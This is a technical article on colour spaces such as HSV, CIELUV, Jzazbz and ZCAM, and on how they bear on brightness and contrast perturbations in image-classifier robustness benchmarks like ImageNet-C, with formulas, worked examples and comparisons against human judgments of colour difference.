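HSV and HLS convert the red, green and blue codes into a hue, a saturation and a third coordinate that resembles lightness. They date from the 1970s, when graphics programmers wanted colour controls that were easy to understand and fast to compute. In HSV the third coordinate is value, V, the largest of the three codes divided by 255. In HLS it is L, the average of the largest and smallest codes, also divided by 255. Neither V nor L accounts for how strongly the eye responds to each primary.

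In HSV, pure blue, pure yellow and white all have a V of 1, although their L* values are 32, 97 and 100. HLS separates white from the other two but gives blue and yellow the same L of 0.5. Raising L to 0.75 at constant hue and saturation turns the blue into (128, 128, 255) and the yellow into (255, 255, 128). This increases L* by 27 units for the blue but only 0.6 for the yellow.

Despite this, HLS is still used for lightness experiments. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether methods for explaining a model's decisions highlight what the model has learned or just what stands out in the image. They took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and reshaped each one's L channel to a fixed distribution with a mean of one half. For the darkened and lightened versions, they used distributions with means of one third and two thirds. For greys, means of one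 third, one half and two thirds correspond to L* values of about 36, 53 and 70, so the two shifts are nearly equal. The initial reshaping also gives dark and light photographs the same L distribution, which a fixed multiplier does not. Strong colours still shift by uneven amounts, but this matters little here because the experiment depended on whether lightness was correlated with the animal or vehicle label, not on equal visible steps.

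Adding a constant c to V while keeping hue and saturation fixed multiplies all three of a pixel's codes by (V + c)/V. HSV saturation is the difference between the largest and smallest codes divided by the largest, so keeping hue and saturation fixed means keeping the ratios between the codes. The factor varies with the pixel's V and is very large for dark pixels. Adding 0.5 to V turns the near-black pixel (1, 1, 1) into a mid-grey and (1, 0, 0) into a strong dark red, about (128, 0, 0). Shadows therefore fill with the same coloured specks as when a tester brightens them at constant chromaticity.

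### Brightness and contrast in ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C, the model for many later robustness benchmarks, uses this operation. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 kinds of perturbation, which they call corruptions, at five levels of severity to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They placed brightness in the weather group because it "varies with daylight intensity", and wrote that contrast depends on the lighting and on the colour of the photographed object.

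The paper refers readers to its code for the formulas. YAMLE, a Python package, includes an adaptation of that code. For brightness, the program converts the image to HSV, changes V and converts back:

V_new = min(V + c, 1), with c = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5

For contrast, it moves each channel x towards m, the mean of that channel over the whole image:

x_new = m + c (x − m), with c = 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05

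Both formulas act on code values scaled to the range 0 to 1, without decoding them to linear light. The brightness levels only lighten an image, and the contrast levels only reduce its contrast. For images of 32 pixels or less, the constants are milder: 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.3 for brightness, and 0.75, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.15 for contrast. At severity 3, the brightness step for a small image is half that for a large one.

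The next table gives the change in L* that each brightness level causes in four colours.

| Severity | Added to V | Grey 60 | Grey 200 | Orange | Pure blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | +11.0 | +9.1 | +6.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | +21.5 | +18.0 | +12.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | +31.6 | +19.4 | +13.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | +41.3 | +19.4 | +13.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | +50.7 | +19.4 | +13.6 | 0 |

The severity levels for the dark grey are almost evenly spaced in L*. The light grey is white by severity 3, and the orange stops changing at the same level because its red channel has reached its maximum. Pure blue never changes because its V is already 1, even though it is the darkest of the three primaries.

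At severity 5, every grey from code 128 upwards becomes white. A dim interior whose greys are all below 128 looks lighter but keeps every difference between them. A snow scene whose greys are all above 128 turns white, leaving only its coloured parts visible. If a classifier fails on the snow scene and succeeds on the interior, the result is weak evidence of its sensitivity to lightness, because only the snow scene has lost content.

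The effect of the contrast formula depends on the photograph's original contrast. At severity 5, the two areas of an image that is half grey 60 and half grey 200 end 7 codes apart, or about 2.7 units of L*. In a hazy image that is half grey 120 and half grey 140, they end one code apart. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved their images as lightly compressed JPEG files, and even light compression could remove a one-code difference.

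The same formula also shifts colour, because each channel has its own mean. The image's average colour stays fixed, and every other colour moves towards it. If the average colour of a sunset photograph is (150, 120, 90), a neutral grey at (200, 200, 200) becomes (160, 136, 112) at severity 3, which is beige.

Hendrycks and Dietterich knew that one severity level is not equally hard for every kind of corruption. They noted that fog tends to hide an object more than brightness does. Their remedy was to divide a model's errors on each corruption, summed over the five levels, by the errors of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

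Corruption Error = (sum of the model's errors) / (sum of AlexNet's errors)

This makes scores for fog and brightness more comparable, but it measures difficulty with an old neural network. It also works on totals over the whole image set, so it cannot correct for the difference between the snow scene and the interior.

### Severity levels in later benchmarks

*Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) applies the five severity levels, which were designed for classifiers, to vision-language models. *SwordBench* (2026) also uses the ImageNet-C corruptions, but leaves out severity 5 because it often hides the object the model should recognise. Saxena and colleagues kept many of the corruption types but set their own three levels, ordered by visible strength within each type.

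*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) describes a more systematic attempt to match severities. Its authors needed levels for six new camera and transmission faults, and calibrated them on 500 images per dataset before testing any model. One of their two measures was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images. The other was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends only on the root-mean-square difference in code values, d:

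PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255/d)

They aimed for a PSNR of about 25 at severity 1, a difference of 14 codes, and of 12 to 14 at severity 5, a difference of 51 to 64 codes. Even after this calibration, they found the new faults at severity 5 were often harsher than the ImageNet-C corruptions at the same level.

PSNR is based on code values, so it could hardly have made the levels visually equal. Adding 51 codes to every pixel of a grey image gives a PSNR of 14 dB, which is severity 5 on their scale. The same change is only severity 2 of ImageNet-C's brightness corruption, and the picture stays fully legible. PSNR also treats the three channels alike. Adding 50 to the green channel of a mid-grey raises L* by 14 units, while adding 50 to its blue channel raises L* by less than 2, but both changes have the same PSNR.

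### Where pixel operations are the better choice

For greys, the case against code values is weak, because the sRGB and L* curves nearly cancel. Above code 23 the combined formula is

L* = 116 ((V + 0.055)/1.055)^0.8 − 16

which is close to a straight line. Over the whole range, L* stays within 3.4 units of the code value expressed as a percentage of 255. A tester working with scanned text or black-and-white photographs in sRGB can add a constant to the codes and get nearly even steps in lightness, provided that few pixels clip. The large errors come from multiplication, clipping and strong colours.

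Pixel operations are also easy to repeat because they need no white point, matrix or assumption about a display. A PyPI package offers all the ImageNet-C corruptions through a single function that takes an image, the name of a corruption and a whole number for severity. Comparing a new model with published ImageNet-C scores requires using those definitions unchanged, including their faults, because scores from a corrected version would not be comparable with the published ones.

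Some robustness tests should change pixel values directly. If another program sends the model images with the wrong gamma, or a preprocessing step adds an offset, the fault occurs in code values, and a test should reproduce it there. Code values also suit many adversarial attacks, which search for the smallest change that fools a particular model and, as Hendrycks and Dietterich describe them, usually measure that change in RGB values. A guarantee that no change of up to 4 codes per channel alters the model's output concerns the input values, so it holds regardless of how the change looks.

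Linear light is the right choice for questions about illumination and exposure, such as whether a driving system still detects a pedestrian when the camera receives a quarter of the light. The test should then reproduce the unequal changes in L*. Scaling the file does not fully imitate a shorter exposure, which would also contain more noise and might recover detail in a sky that the original photograph had clipped to white. Halving the light in the file turns that sky into a flat grey at code 188.

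## The Jzazbz colour space

L* and sRGB code values both stop at white. In a high dynamic range (HDR) image, a lamp or a glint on water can be many times brighter than a white sheet of paper, and the television formats for such images allow up to 10,000 cd/m². HDR images often also have a wide gamut, with stronger reds, greens and blues than sRGB can store. Safdar, Cui and colleagues (2017) proposed Jzazbz as a single space for both HDR and wide-gamut images in *Perceptually uniform color space for image signals including high dynamic range*. Jz is lightness, az runs from green to red, and bz runs from blue to yellow.

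### What the designers wanted

Safdar's 2017 talk to the International Color Consortium, *An Efficient Uniform Color Space for High Dynamic Range and Wide Gamut*, listed five criteria for such a space. Equal distances should correspond to equal perceived differences, whether small or large. Colours of the same hue should lie on a straight line from the grey axis. Greys should converge on that axis. The lightness scale should work for luminances from 0 to 10,000 cd/m². The space should also stay uniform over the gamut of Rec. 2020, a television standard whose primaries each correspond to a single wavelength of light.

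The straight hue lines matter when a program changes only chroma. In CIELAB, a strong blue drifts towards purple as its chroma falls, even though its computed hue angle stays the same. A test meant only to fade colours would therefore also change their perceived hue.

The space also had to be quick to compute. Safdar and colleagues started from the structure of ICtCp, which Dolby had proposed for HDR video, and added two short steps, one to straighten lines of constant hue and one to adjust lightness. They fitted constants to existing sets of human judgments and kept other sets for testing.

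### From XYZ to three cone-like signals

The input to the Jzazbz conversion is XYZ under D65, in cd/m². An sRGB file gives only relative XYZ, so the program first multiplies all three values by the luminance of white on an assumed display. With white at 100 cd/m², the orange pixel (200, 100, 50) has XYZ = (28.95, 21.62, 5.67).

The first step adjusts X and Y:

X′ = b X − (b − 1) Z, with b = 1.15

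Y′ = g Y − (g − 1) X, with g = 0.66

This step sets X′ to 1.15 X − 0.15 Z and Y′ to 0.66 Y + 0.34 X, and leaves Z unchanged. It straightens the lines of constant hue, especially for blue. For the orange, it gives X′ = 32.45 and Y′ = 24.12.

The second step turns these values into L, M and S, which approximate the responses of the eye's three types of cone, sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths. This L is unrelated to L*. Each signal is a weighted sum of X′, Y′ and Z, and each column of the table gives the weights for one signal.

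| | L | M | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of X′ | 0.41478972 | −0.20151 | −0.0166008 |
| Weight of Y′ | 0.579999 | 1.120649 | 0.2648 |
| Weight of Z | 0.014648 | 0.0531008 | 0.6684799 |

The orange has LMS = (27.53, 20.79, 9.63). A white of 100 cd/m² gives about 97.2 for L, M and S, and any grey gives three nearly equal values. Both steps are linear, so a program can merge them into one matrix.

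### The perceptual quantizer

The third step compresses each signal with a modified form of the perceptual quantizer (PQ), a transfer function that Dolby completed in 2012. ITU's *Image parameter values for high dynamic range television for use in production* (2025) gives the standard version, in which x is luminance divided by 10,000 cd/m²:

V = ((c₁ + c₂ xⁿ) / (1 + c₃ xⁿ))^m

| Constant | Definition | Value |
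|---|---|---|
| n | 2610/2¹⁴ | 0.15930 |
| m | 2523/2⁵ | 78.84375 |
| c₁ | 3424/2¹² | 0.8359375 |
| c₂ | 2413/2⁷ | 18.8515625 |
| c₃ | 2392/2⁷ | 18.6875 |

Because c₁ + c₂ equals 1 + c₃, a luminance of 10,000 cd/m² gives exactly 1.

Dolby needed a code in which viewers could not distinguish neighbouring values, so that smooth skies would not show bands. According to *The Perceptual Quantizer* (Kunkel, 2022), a gamma curve or a logarithm follows perception only in parts of the HDR range and would need too many bits. Designing such a code is difficult because the eye's sensitivity depends on the light to which it has adapted, and the file cannot record whether a viewer is looking at a dark corner of the picture or at its bright sky.

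Dolby's engineers therefore designed for the worst case. At every luminance they assumed an eye at its most sensitive, using Peter Barten's model of the faintest contrast people can see. The model gives a threshold contrast m_t at a luminance L_j, and the next distinguishable level is

L_(j+1) = L_j (1 + m_t) / (1 − m_t)

If m_t were 0.5 per cent, each level would be 1 per cent brighter than the last. Repeating the calculation with fractions of a JND produced a table of levels, and the PQ formula is a smooth curve fitted to that table. An earlier greyscale for medical displays also used Barten's model, but its steps were visible on Dolby's test display, especially in dark tones. Dolby changed the model's parameters, for instance widening the assumed field of view from 2 to 40 degrees, and checked the result with observers. Limiting luminance to 10,000 cd/m² let the steps fit into 12 bits.

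PQ works in absolute luminance because the threshold at 1 cd/m² differs from the threshold at 1,000 cd/m². It is a poor lightness scale because it adds up thresholds for an eye that readapts at every luminance level, whereas a person judging the lightness of a grey sees it beside a white.

Safdar and colleagues refitted the outer exponent and arrived at a value 1.7 times as large:

p = 1.7 × 2523/2⁵ = 134.034375

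L′ = ((c₁ + c₂ (L/10,000)ⁿ) / (1 + c₃ (L/10,000)ⁿ))^p

M′ and S′ are computed in the same way from M and S. Using the larger exponent is equivalent to raising the PQ value to the power 1.7. For the orange, L′, M′ and S′ are 0.1975, 0.1764 and 0.1268.

### Iz, az, bz and Jz

The fourth step combines the compressed signals:

Iz = 0.5 L′ + 0.5 M′

az = 3.524000 L′ − 4.066708 M′ + 0.542708 S′

bz = 0.199076 L′ + 1.096799 M′ − 1.295875 S′

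Iz is a first estimate of lightness. The coefficients of az add up to zero, as do those of bz, so a colour with three equal signals has no chroma. The signals of a grey are only nearly equal, so it has a tiny amount of chroma. W3C's *CSS Color HDR Module Level 1*, a draft extension of the web's styling language, gives white an az of −0.00016 and a bz of −0.00012. This chroma is invisible, but computing a hue angle from it gives a meaningless 217 degrees. The draft treats hue as undefined only when chroma is at most 0.0000026, which is less than the chroma of its own white. A tester who sorts pixels by hue should use a much higher threshold.

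The last step bends the lightness scale:

Jz = (1 + d) Iz / (1 + d Iz) − d₀, with d = −0.56 and d₀ = 1.6295499532821566 × 10⁻¹¹

The PQ formula returns a tiny positive number for black, and the constant d₀ brings this to exactly zero. The constant d has a much larger effect. It leaves 0 and 1 unchanged but compresses the dark end and stretches the bright end, so the slope of Jz against Iz rises from 0.44 at zero to 2.27 at one.

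Each change to PQ lowers the value of a mid-grey relative to white. On a display with white at 100 cd/m², a grey with an L* of 50 has 69 per cent of white's standard PQ value. The larger exponent reduces this to 53 per cent, and the last step reduces it to 48 per cent, close to the 50 per cent on the L* scale.

Rousselot, Le Meur and colleagues (2019) point out in *Quality Assessment of HDR/WCG Images Using HDR Uniform Color Spaces* that the lightness judgments used to tune this last step came from an experiment with a white of 997 cd/m². An ordinary monitor is far dimmer, so applying Jz to sRGB files uses the curve far from the conditions of that experiment.

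Chroma, hue and colour difference follow the same pattern as in CIELUV:

Cz = √(az² + bz²)

hz = arctan(bz/az), computed with atan2

ΔEz = √((ΔJz)² + (Δaz)² + (Δbz)²)

The orange has a Jz of 0.0919 and a chroma of 0.0833, which is 50 per cent of white's Jz of 0.1672. The corresponding proportion is 58 per cent in CIELAB and 89 per cent in CIELUV, so Jzazbz gives a change of colour less weight relative to a change of lightness than either older space does.

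### The way back

To turn a changed Jz into pixel values, a program reverses the steps, starting with the lightness curve:

Iz = (Jz + d₀) / (1 + d − d (Jz + d₀))

It then recovers the three compressed signals, here with coefficients rounded from those in the W3C draft:

L′ = Iz + 0.138605 az + 0.058047 bz

M′ = Iz − 0.138605 az − 0.058047 bz

S′ = Iz − 0.096019 az − 0.811892 bz

Undoing the modified PQ curve gives L, and M and S in the same way:

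L = 10,000 × ((c₁ − L′^(1/p)) / (c₃ L′^(1/p) − c₂))^(1/n)

The inverse matrix returns X′, Y′ and Z:

X′ = 1.924226 L − 1.004792 M + 0.037651 S

Y′ = 0.350317 L + 0.726481 M − 0.065384 S

Z = −0.090983 L − 0.312728 M + 1.522767 S

The program has to find X before Y, because the formula for Y uses it:

X = (X′ + (b − 1) Z) / b

Y = (Y′ + (g − 1) X) / g

Dividing by the assumed luminance of white finally gives relative XYZ, ready for conversion to sRGB.

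Jzazbz also contains coordinates that correspond to no real light. If a tester lowers the orange's Jz below 0.027 while keeping az and bz fixed, S′ becomes negative. The ITU's inverse of PQ replaces the negative quantity with zero, while the W3C code keeps the minus sign, so the two return different colours. The pixel leaves the sRGB gamut well before Jz falls that low.

### Errors in circulation

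The minus sign of d is easy to lose. Text copied from Safdar's slides shows "0.56", while Colour Developers' *Source code for colour.models.jzazbz*, the W3C draft and Rousselot and colleagues all have −0.56. A range check will not reveal the mistake, because the scale runs from 0 to 1 with either sign. With +0.56, the curve bends the other way, stretching dark tones and compressing highlights, and the orange's Jz becomes 0.264, almost three times the correct value.

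The formulas that Rousselot and colleagues print differ from the original in two other ways. They use the standard PQ curve, without the factor of 1.7, and they swap az and bz. Swapping the axes does not affect chroma or colour difference, but it moves the orange's hue angle from 55 to 35 degrees.

The W3C sample code multiplies XYZ by 203 when converting to Jzazbz but does not divide by 203 when converting back. The resulting XYZ values are therefore in cd/m², and a program that treats them as relative will be wrong by a factor of 203.

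Converting white is a quick test for most of these faults. The table assumes a display with white at 100 cd/m².

| Implementation | Jz of white |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.167 |
| d = +0.56 | 0.416 |
| Standard PQ exponent | 0.310 |
| Relative XYZ as input, with Y = 1 | 0.018 |

### Absolute luminance

The last row shows the most common mistake in practice. Most colour software scales XYZ so that white has a Y of 1. Putting these values into the Jzazbz formulas causes no error, but the results are those for a display whose white is 1 cd/m², about as bright as a very dim night light.

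An example in the documentation of the Python library Colour illustrates the problem. It converts XYZ = (0.2065, 0.1220, 0.0514) to a Jz of 0.0054, which is correct for a nearly black colour of 0.12 cd/m². The library warns that the transfer function is absolute, but a reader could easily take the input for a reddish surface that reflects 12 per cent of the light. On a display with white at 100 cd/m², that surface would have a Jz of 0.0747, about 14 times as much, and a hue angle of 34 degrees instead of 30. In a test, this mistake would confine every pixel to a Jz between 0 and 0.018, so a planned severity step of 0.02 would be larger than the distance from black to white.

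Even with correct input, an ordinary image uses only the bottom of the scale, because the top is for light that ordinary monitors cannot produce.

| Luminance of a neutral colour (cd/m²) | Jz |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.060 |
| 80 | 0.153 |
| 100 | 0.167 |
| 203 | 0.222 |
| 1,000 | 0.409 |
| 10,000 | 0.989 |

Standards and software use at least three different luminances for the white of an sRGB file. The sRGB reference display has a white of 80 cd/m². Color, a library for the Elixir programming language, uses 100 cd/m² by default. The ITU places the white of a fully reflecting card at 203 cd/m² in HDR television, and the W3C draft uses that value to convert ordinary colours.

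None of them describes what a particular viewer sees. Lilley (2024), who edits the W3C draft, wrote that the draft could recommend 203 cd/m² for such calculations but not require it, since users adjust their screens. Lilley also listed the nominal white luminances of other encodings, such as 160 cd/m² for Adobe RGB, and remarked that nobody had paid them much attention while all luminances were relative to white.

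The choice changes the result considerably. The next table follows the orange pixel through the transform for two displays.

| | White at 100 cd/m² | White at 200 cd/m² |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 28.95, 21.62, 5.67 | 57.90, 43.25, 11.33 |
| L, M, S | 27.53, 20.79, 9.63 | 55.06, 41.58, 19.27 |
| L′, M′, S′ | 0.1975, 0.1764, 0.1268 | 0.2568, 0.2315, 0.1710 |
| Iz | 0.1869 | 0.2442 |
| Jz | 0.0919 | 0.1244 |
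| az, bz | 0.0475, 0.0685 | 0.0562, 0.0835 |
| Chroma | 0.0833 | 0.1007 |
| Hue angle | 55.3° | 56.0° |
| Jz as a share of white's | 55% | 56% |

Doubling the assumed luminance of white raises the orange's Jz by 35 per cent and its chroma by 21 per cent, although the file is the same. For a mid-grey, a step of 0.01 in Jz equals 6.0 units of L* if white is at 100 cd/m² but 4.6 units if it is at 200. A description of a perturbation as a 0.01 reduction in Jz is therefore incomplete without the assumed white. Stating Jz as a share of white's Jz removes most of this dependence, as the last row shows, but some remains because the curve has a different shape at different light levels.

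Jzazbz's dependence on absolute luminance is useful when the real luminances are known, since L* does not account for them. HDR files encoded with PQ specify these luminances, so the tester does not have to assume them.

### Jz and L* compared

The two scales are easier to compare when Jz is expressed as a percentage of its value for white. The last row of the table is for a highlight ten times as bright as white. The L* formula still returns a number at that level, although the CIE does not define the scale there.

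| Grey | L* | Jz, white at 100 cd/m² | Jz, white at 1,000 cd/m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code 1 | 0.3 | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Code 10 | 2.7 | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| L* of 20 | 20 | 19.5% | 24.5% |
| L* of 50 | 50 | 48.1% | 52.2% |
| L* of 90 | 90 | 89.5% | 90.3% |
| White | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Ten times white | 234 | 245% | 242% |

The two scales agree within 2 points on the ordinary display from an L* of 20 up to white. A tester who works with SDR greys in that range gains little from Jzazbz, and L* is simpler.

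L* and Jz disagree near black. The step from code 10 to code 0 covers 2.7 units of L* but 5 per cent of the Jz scale. The straight segment of L* in this range follows from the algebra of joining two curves, whereas Jz has no straight segment there and its slope comes from a formula fitted to contrast thresholds. That fit does not make Jz reliable for very dark pixels, because real screens are never fully black. According to the W3C draft, black on the standard sRGB display has a luminance of 0.2 cd/m². That light alone has a Jz of 0.0063, or 4 per cent of white's, and it hides most of the difference between the lowest codes. A careful test of very dark images would add the display's black level to XYZ before converting to Jzazbz.

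Near white the slopes are almost equal. The important difference is above white, where only Jz is defined, so in an HDR image the tester can lighten a white wall and the lamp in front of it by the same amount of Jz.

The scales also differ for strong colours, because L* depends only on luminance, while Jz is computed from L and M, which are different mixtures of X, Y and Z.

| Colour | L* | Jz as a share of white's, white at 100 cd/m² |
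|---|---|---|
| Grey (128, 128, 128) | 53.6 | 52% |
| Orange (200, 100, 50) | 53.6 | 55% |
| Pure red | 53.2 | 59% |
| Pure green | 87.7 | 79% |
| Pure blue | 32.3 | 41% |

The orange has a higher Jz than the grey of the same luminance. The grey that matches pure blue in luminance has a share of 31 per cent, and pure blue's share is about 10 percentage points higher. Red and blue shift in the direction of the Helmholtz–Kohlrausch effect, but green shifts the opposite way, so Jz is not a general correction for that effect.

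A tester who removes the colour from an image therefore has to decide which quantity to hold constant. The grey with the same Jz as pure blue emits almost twice as much light as the blue. Setting az and bz to zero would considerably increase the light from a blue sky or a blue car, and a model might respond to the extra light instead of the missing colour.

### The revised signal in ZCAM

Jzazbz does not account for the background or the light in the room. In *A Colour Appearance Model based on Jzazbz Colour Space*, Safdar, Hardeberg and colleagues (2018) began to build a model that would, because they considered existing appearance models complicated and mathematically troublesome. *ZCAM, a colour appearance model* (Safdar, Hardeberg and Luo, 2021) presents the finished version, which has a revised lightness signal.

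Colour Developers' *Source code for colour.appearance.zcam* shows the change. ZCAM keeps the first three steps and the formulas for az and bz, but uses only the medium-wavelength signal for Iz:

Iz = M′ − d₀, with d₀ = 3.7035226210190005 × 10⁻¹¹

The new d₀ is the old one divided by 0.44, the slope of the Jz curve at zero, because ZCAM subtracts d₀ before any nonlinear rescaling. The revision has almost no effect on greys, since their L′ and M′ are almost equal. For the orange at 100 cd/m², Iz falls from 0.187 to 0.176, close to the 0.177 of the grey (128, 128, 128). For pure blue, Iz rises from 0.145 to 0.158, moving blue even further from the grey of equal luminance.

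ZCAM also drops the formula with d. It computes the brightness of the colour and of a stated white, and defines lightness as their ratio. Most of the factors cancel, leaving

Jz = 100 (Iz / Iz,w)^q, with q = 1.6 Fs / Fb^0.12

Iz,w is the value of Iz for white. Fs depends on the surround and is 0.69 for average, 0.59 for dim and 0.525 for dark. Fb is the square root of the ratio of the background's luminance to white's. On a display with white at 100 cd/m² and a background at 20 per cent of that luminance, the orange has a lightness of 50 in an average surround, 55 in a dim one and 59 in a dark one, while its L* is 53.6 in all three.

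ZCAM's lightness has the same symbol, Jz, as the first coordinate of Jzazbz, but it runs from 0 to 100 for surfaces and higher for lights brighter than white. A reported change of 5 in Jz must therefore refer to ZCAM, while a change of 0.005 probably refers to Jzazbz.

ZCAM needs more information than most image collections provide: the absolute luminance of white, the light to which the viewer has adapted, the background and the surround. For a robustness test on ordinary photographs, the tester would have to assume these viewing conditions, whereas Jzazbz needs only one such number. According to Colour Developers, who had to choose a method for their library, the 2021 ZCAM paper also does not specify how to adapt colours from another white to D65. This does not affect sRGB files, whose white is already D65.

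## How closely these spaces match human judgments of colour

Researchers test whether equal distances in a colour space look equal by asking people to judge how different two colours look, then comparing the judgments with the distances. Distances in both CIELUV and Jzazbz have sizeable errors when compared with these judgments. Most of the data also cover colour differences far smaller than the changes in a typical robustness test.

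### How people judge colour differences

To measure the just-noticeable difference, Basova, Gladilin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Color Difference Models for Wide Color Gamut*, had observers watch a patch that switched every 1.5 seconds between a reference colour and a second colour. The observers moved the second colour away from the reference in small steps until they could see the switch. For larger differences, the researchers showed two greys with a fixed difference, and observers adjusted another pair until the two colours looked as different as the greys.

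Thresholds in many directions around one colour form an ellipse on a chromaticity diagram, or an ellipsoid if lightness varies too. David MacAdam published the best-known set, for 25 colours, in 1942. On the older x, y diagram, the ellipses for greens are many times the size of those for blues.

In a perfectly uniform space, all the ellipsoids would be spheres of the same size. A space lacks local uniformity if the threshold around a single colour depends on direction, which stretches the ellipsoid. It lacks global uniformity if ellipsoids around different colours differ in size.

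Other data sets record how large people judge visible colour differences to be. Most comparisons use COMBVD, which combines 3,813 colour pairs from six experiments, largely with printed and textile samples. The two colours in each pair are less than about 5 CIELAB units apart.

### The STRESS index

Researchers usually sum up the agreement in one number, the standardized residual sum of squares (STRESS). Each pair has a computed difference ΔE and a judged difference ΔV. The formula first finds a scaling factor F, so that a space does not lose marks for using large or small units:

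F = Σ ΔE² / Σ (ΔE ΔV)

STRESS = 100 √( Σ (ΔE − F ΔV)² / Σ (F ΔV)² )

A STRESS score of 0 means that computed and judged differences are exactly proportional. If all the pairs look equally different but a space gives half of them twice the distance it gives the others, its STRESS is 32. If it gives them three times the distance, its STRESS is 45.

In the experiments that *Optimizing Color-Difference Formulas for 3D-Printed Objects* analyses, the variability between observers was about 30 STRESS units, so a formula that scored near 30 matched the average judgment about as well as a typical observer did.

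### Alternatives to CIELUV and Jzazbz

Four other systems appear in most comparisons.

CIEDE2000 adjusts CIELAB's differences in lightness, chroma and hue with about 17 fitted constants. It defines no coordinates, so a tester can use it to measure a perturbation but not as axes along which to move a pixel.

The colour space CAM16-UCS is based on the colour appearance model CAM16 and needs the viewing conditions as inputs. ICtCp is Dolby's colour space for HDR video, and Safdar and colleagues modelled Jzazbz on it.

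Oklab is a simple colour space that web designers use for gradients. Björn Ottosson designed it by fitting it to colour pairs generated with CAM16 and to hue data. Uchida (2026) points out in *Oklch+* that this fitting required no human ratings of how large a colour difference looks.

### Scores for small differences

The first column of scores below comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improvements to the CIELUV color space*, and the second from Yıldız (2026), in *Helmlab*. Both used the COMBVD experiments but prepared the data differently. The third column gives scores for about 2,700 colour pairs that Basova and colleagues measured, many of them very vivid or very bright, with luminances up to 1,611 cd/m².

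| Space or formula | COMBVD, 2023 test | COMBVD, 2026 test | Vivid and bright colours, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIELUV | 46.1 | – | – |
| CIELAB | 43.9 | 42.9 | – |
| Jzazbz | – | 41.9 | 58.3 |
| ICtCp | – | – | 63.5 |
| Oklab | – | 47.4 | 63.3 |
| CAM16-UCS | 29.6 | 33.5 | 62.5 |
| CIEDE2000 | 27.5 | 29.2 | 69.3 |

On COMBVD, CIELUV and Jzazbz both match human judgments much less closely than CAM16-UCS and CIEDE2000 do. A space that exaggerated half of the differences threefold would score about the same as CIELUV. Refitting CIELUV's constants to the same data lowered its score only to 38.8, so the form of its equations causes much of the error. CIELAB does slightly better than CIELUV, but Wang and colleagues found the difference statistically significant in only one of the four individual data sets.

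CIEDE2000 ranks first on COMBVD but last on the vivid and bright colours, where Jzazbz has the lowest (best) score in the table. The ranking on those colours is uncertain because the confidence ranges overlap.

The ranking also largely disappears on ordinary screens. Yıldız collected 3,552 judgments from at least 71 people on their own monitors, and CIELAB, Jzazbz, Oklab, CAM16-UCS and CIEDE2000 all scored between 57 and 63. The observers came from a personal network, and their displays were uncalibrated, though the people who view a test's images often use uncalibrated displays too.

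### Scores for lightness alone

A tester who changes only lightness needs to know how well a space predicts differences in lightness. On the 142 COMBVD pairs that Uchida selected because they differ mainly in lightness, Oklab scored 28.3, better than CIEDE2000's 31.3, although Oklab does much worse than CIEDE2000 on the whole collection. For greys, Oklab's lightness is the cube root of relative luminance, so a simple curve of the same family as L* can predict lightness differences well. However, the sample is small, and the comparison does not test L* itself.

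CIEDE2000 nevertheless corrects L*, dividing each lightness difference by

S_L = 1 + 0.015 (L − 50)² / √(20 + (L − 50)²)

where L is the average L* of the pair. A difference of one unit counts in full at L* = 50 but only 63 per cent as much at L* = 10 or 90.

The backgrounds in the experiments probably explain part of this pattern. They reflected between 11 and 25 per cent of the light (an L* of 39 to 57), and people see lightness differences best between colours that are close to the background in lightness. The background varies within a photograph, so applying the correction to every pixel could introduce a new error.

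### The 2017 comparison

When Safdar and colleagues introduced Jzazbz, they compared it with CIELAB, CAM16-UCS and ICtCp. In a 2017 talk, Safdar listed the data sets and gave the following ranking.

| Property | Data for fitting or reference | Data for testing | Rank of Jzazbz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small differences | COMBVD | – | Second |
| Large differences | – | Optical Society of America (OSA) pairs | First |
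| Uniformity | COMBVD ellipses | MacAdam ellipses, Munsell samples | First in a wide gamut |
| Hue linearity | Hung and Berns | Ebner and Fairchild; Xiao and colleagues | First |
| Lightness over a wide range | RIT SL2 | RIT SL1 | First |

The result for large differences is the most relevant to robustness tests and is also fairly strong, because the designers had not fitted Jzazbz to the OSA pairs. The result for small differences is weaker, since Jzazbz came second even on data used to fit it.

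The 2017 comparison left out CIELUV. *Investigating Performance of Uniform Color Spaces* (Safdar, Luo and Cui, 2016) had tested six spaces, including CIELUV, and found that a forerunner of Jzazbz did best on most measures.

### An error score for the whole gamut

Human judgments exist for only a small part of any gamut, so Azimi, Kim and colleagues used models that predict the just-noticeable difference at any colour (*A Perceptual Uniformity Error Metric*, Electronic Imaging conference proceedings, March 2026).

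They chose 125,000 colours, on a grid of 50 × 50 × 50 in linear RGB with logarithmic spacing, and 40 directions from each colour. This gave 5 million thresholds. For each space they computed the length r of every threshold and compared it with the geometric mean of them all, r₀:

error = average of |log₂(r / r₀)|

An error of 0 means perfect uniformity, both local and global. An error of 1 means that the space's distances for just-noticeable differences are too large or too small by a factor of two on average.

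They ran the calculation with both CIEDE2000, using a difference of 1 as the threshold, and a model of banding, the visible steps that appear in a smooth gradient with too few code values. The model splits the steps into spatial frequencies, weights each by the eye's sensitivity to it, and predicts the step height that people detect 75 per cent of the time.

The table gives the errors for SDR colours with white at 100 cd/m², and the average factor each error corresponds to. Gamma RGB uses the sRGB primaries and a power of 2.2, so it is close to ordinary code values.

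| Space | Error with CIEDE2000 | Factor | Error with banding model | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear RGB | 0.826 | 1.77 | 0.901 | 1.87 |
| Gamma RGB | 0.591 | 1.51 | 0.491 | 1.41 |
| CIELUV | 0.513 | 1.43 | 0.388 | 1.31 |
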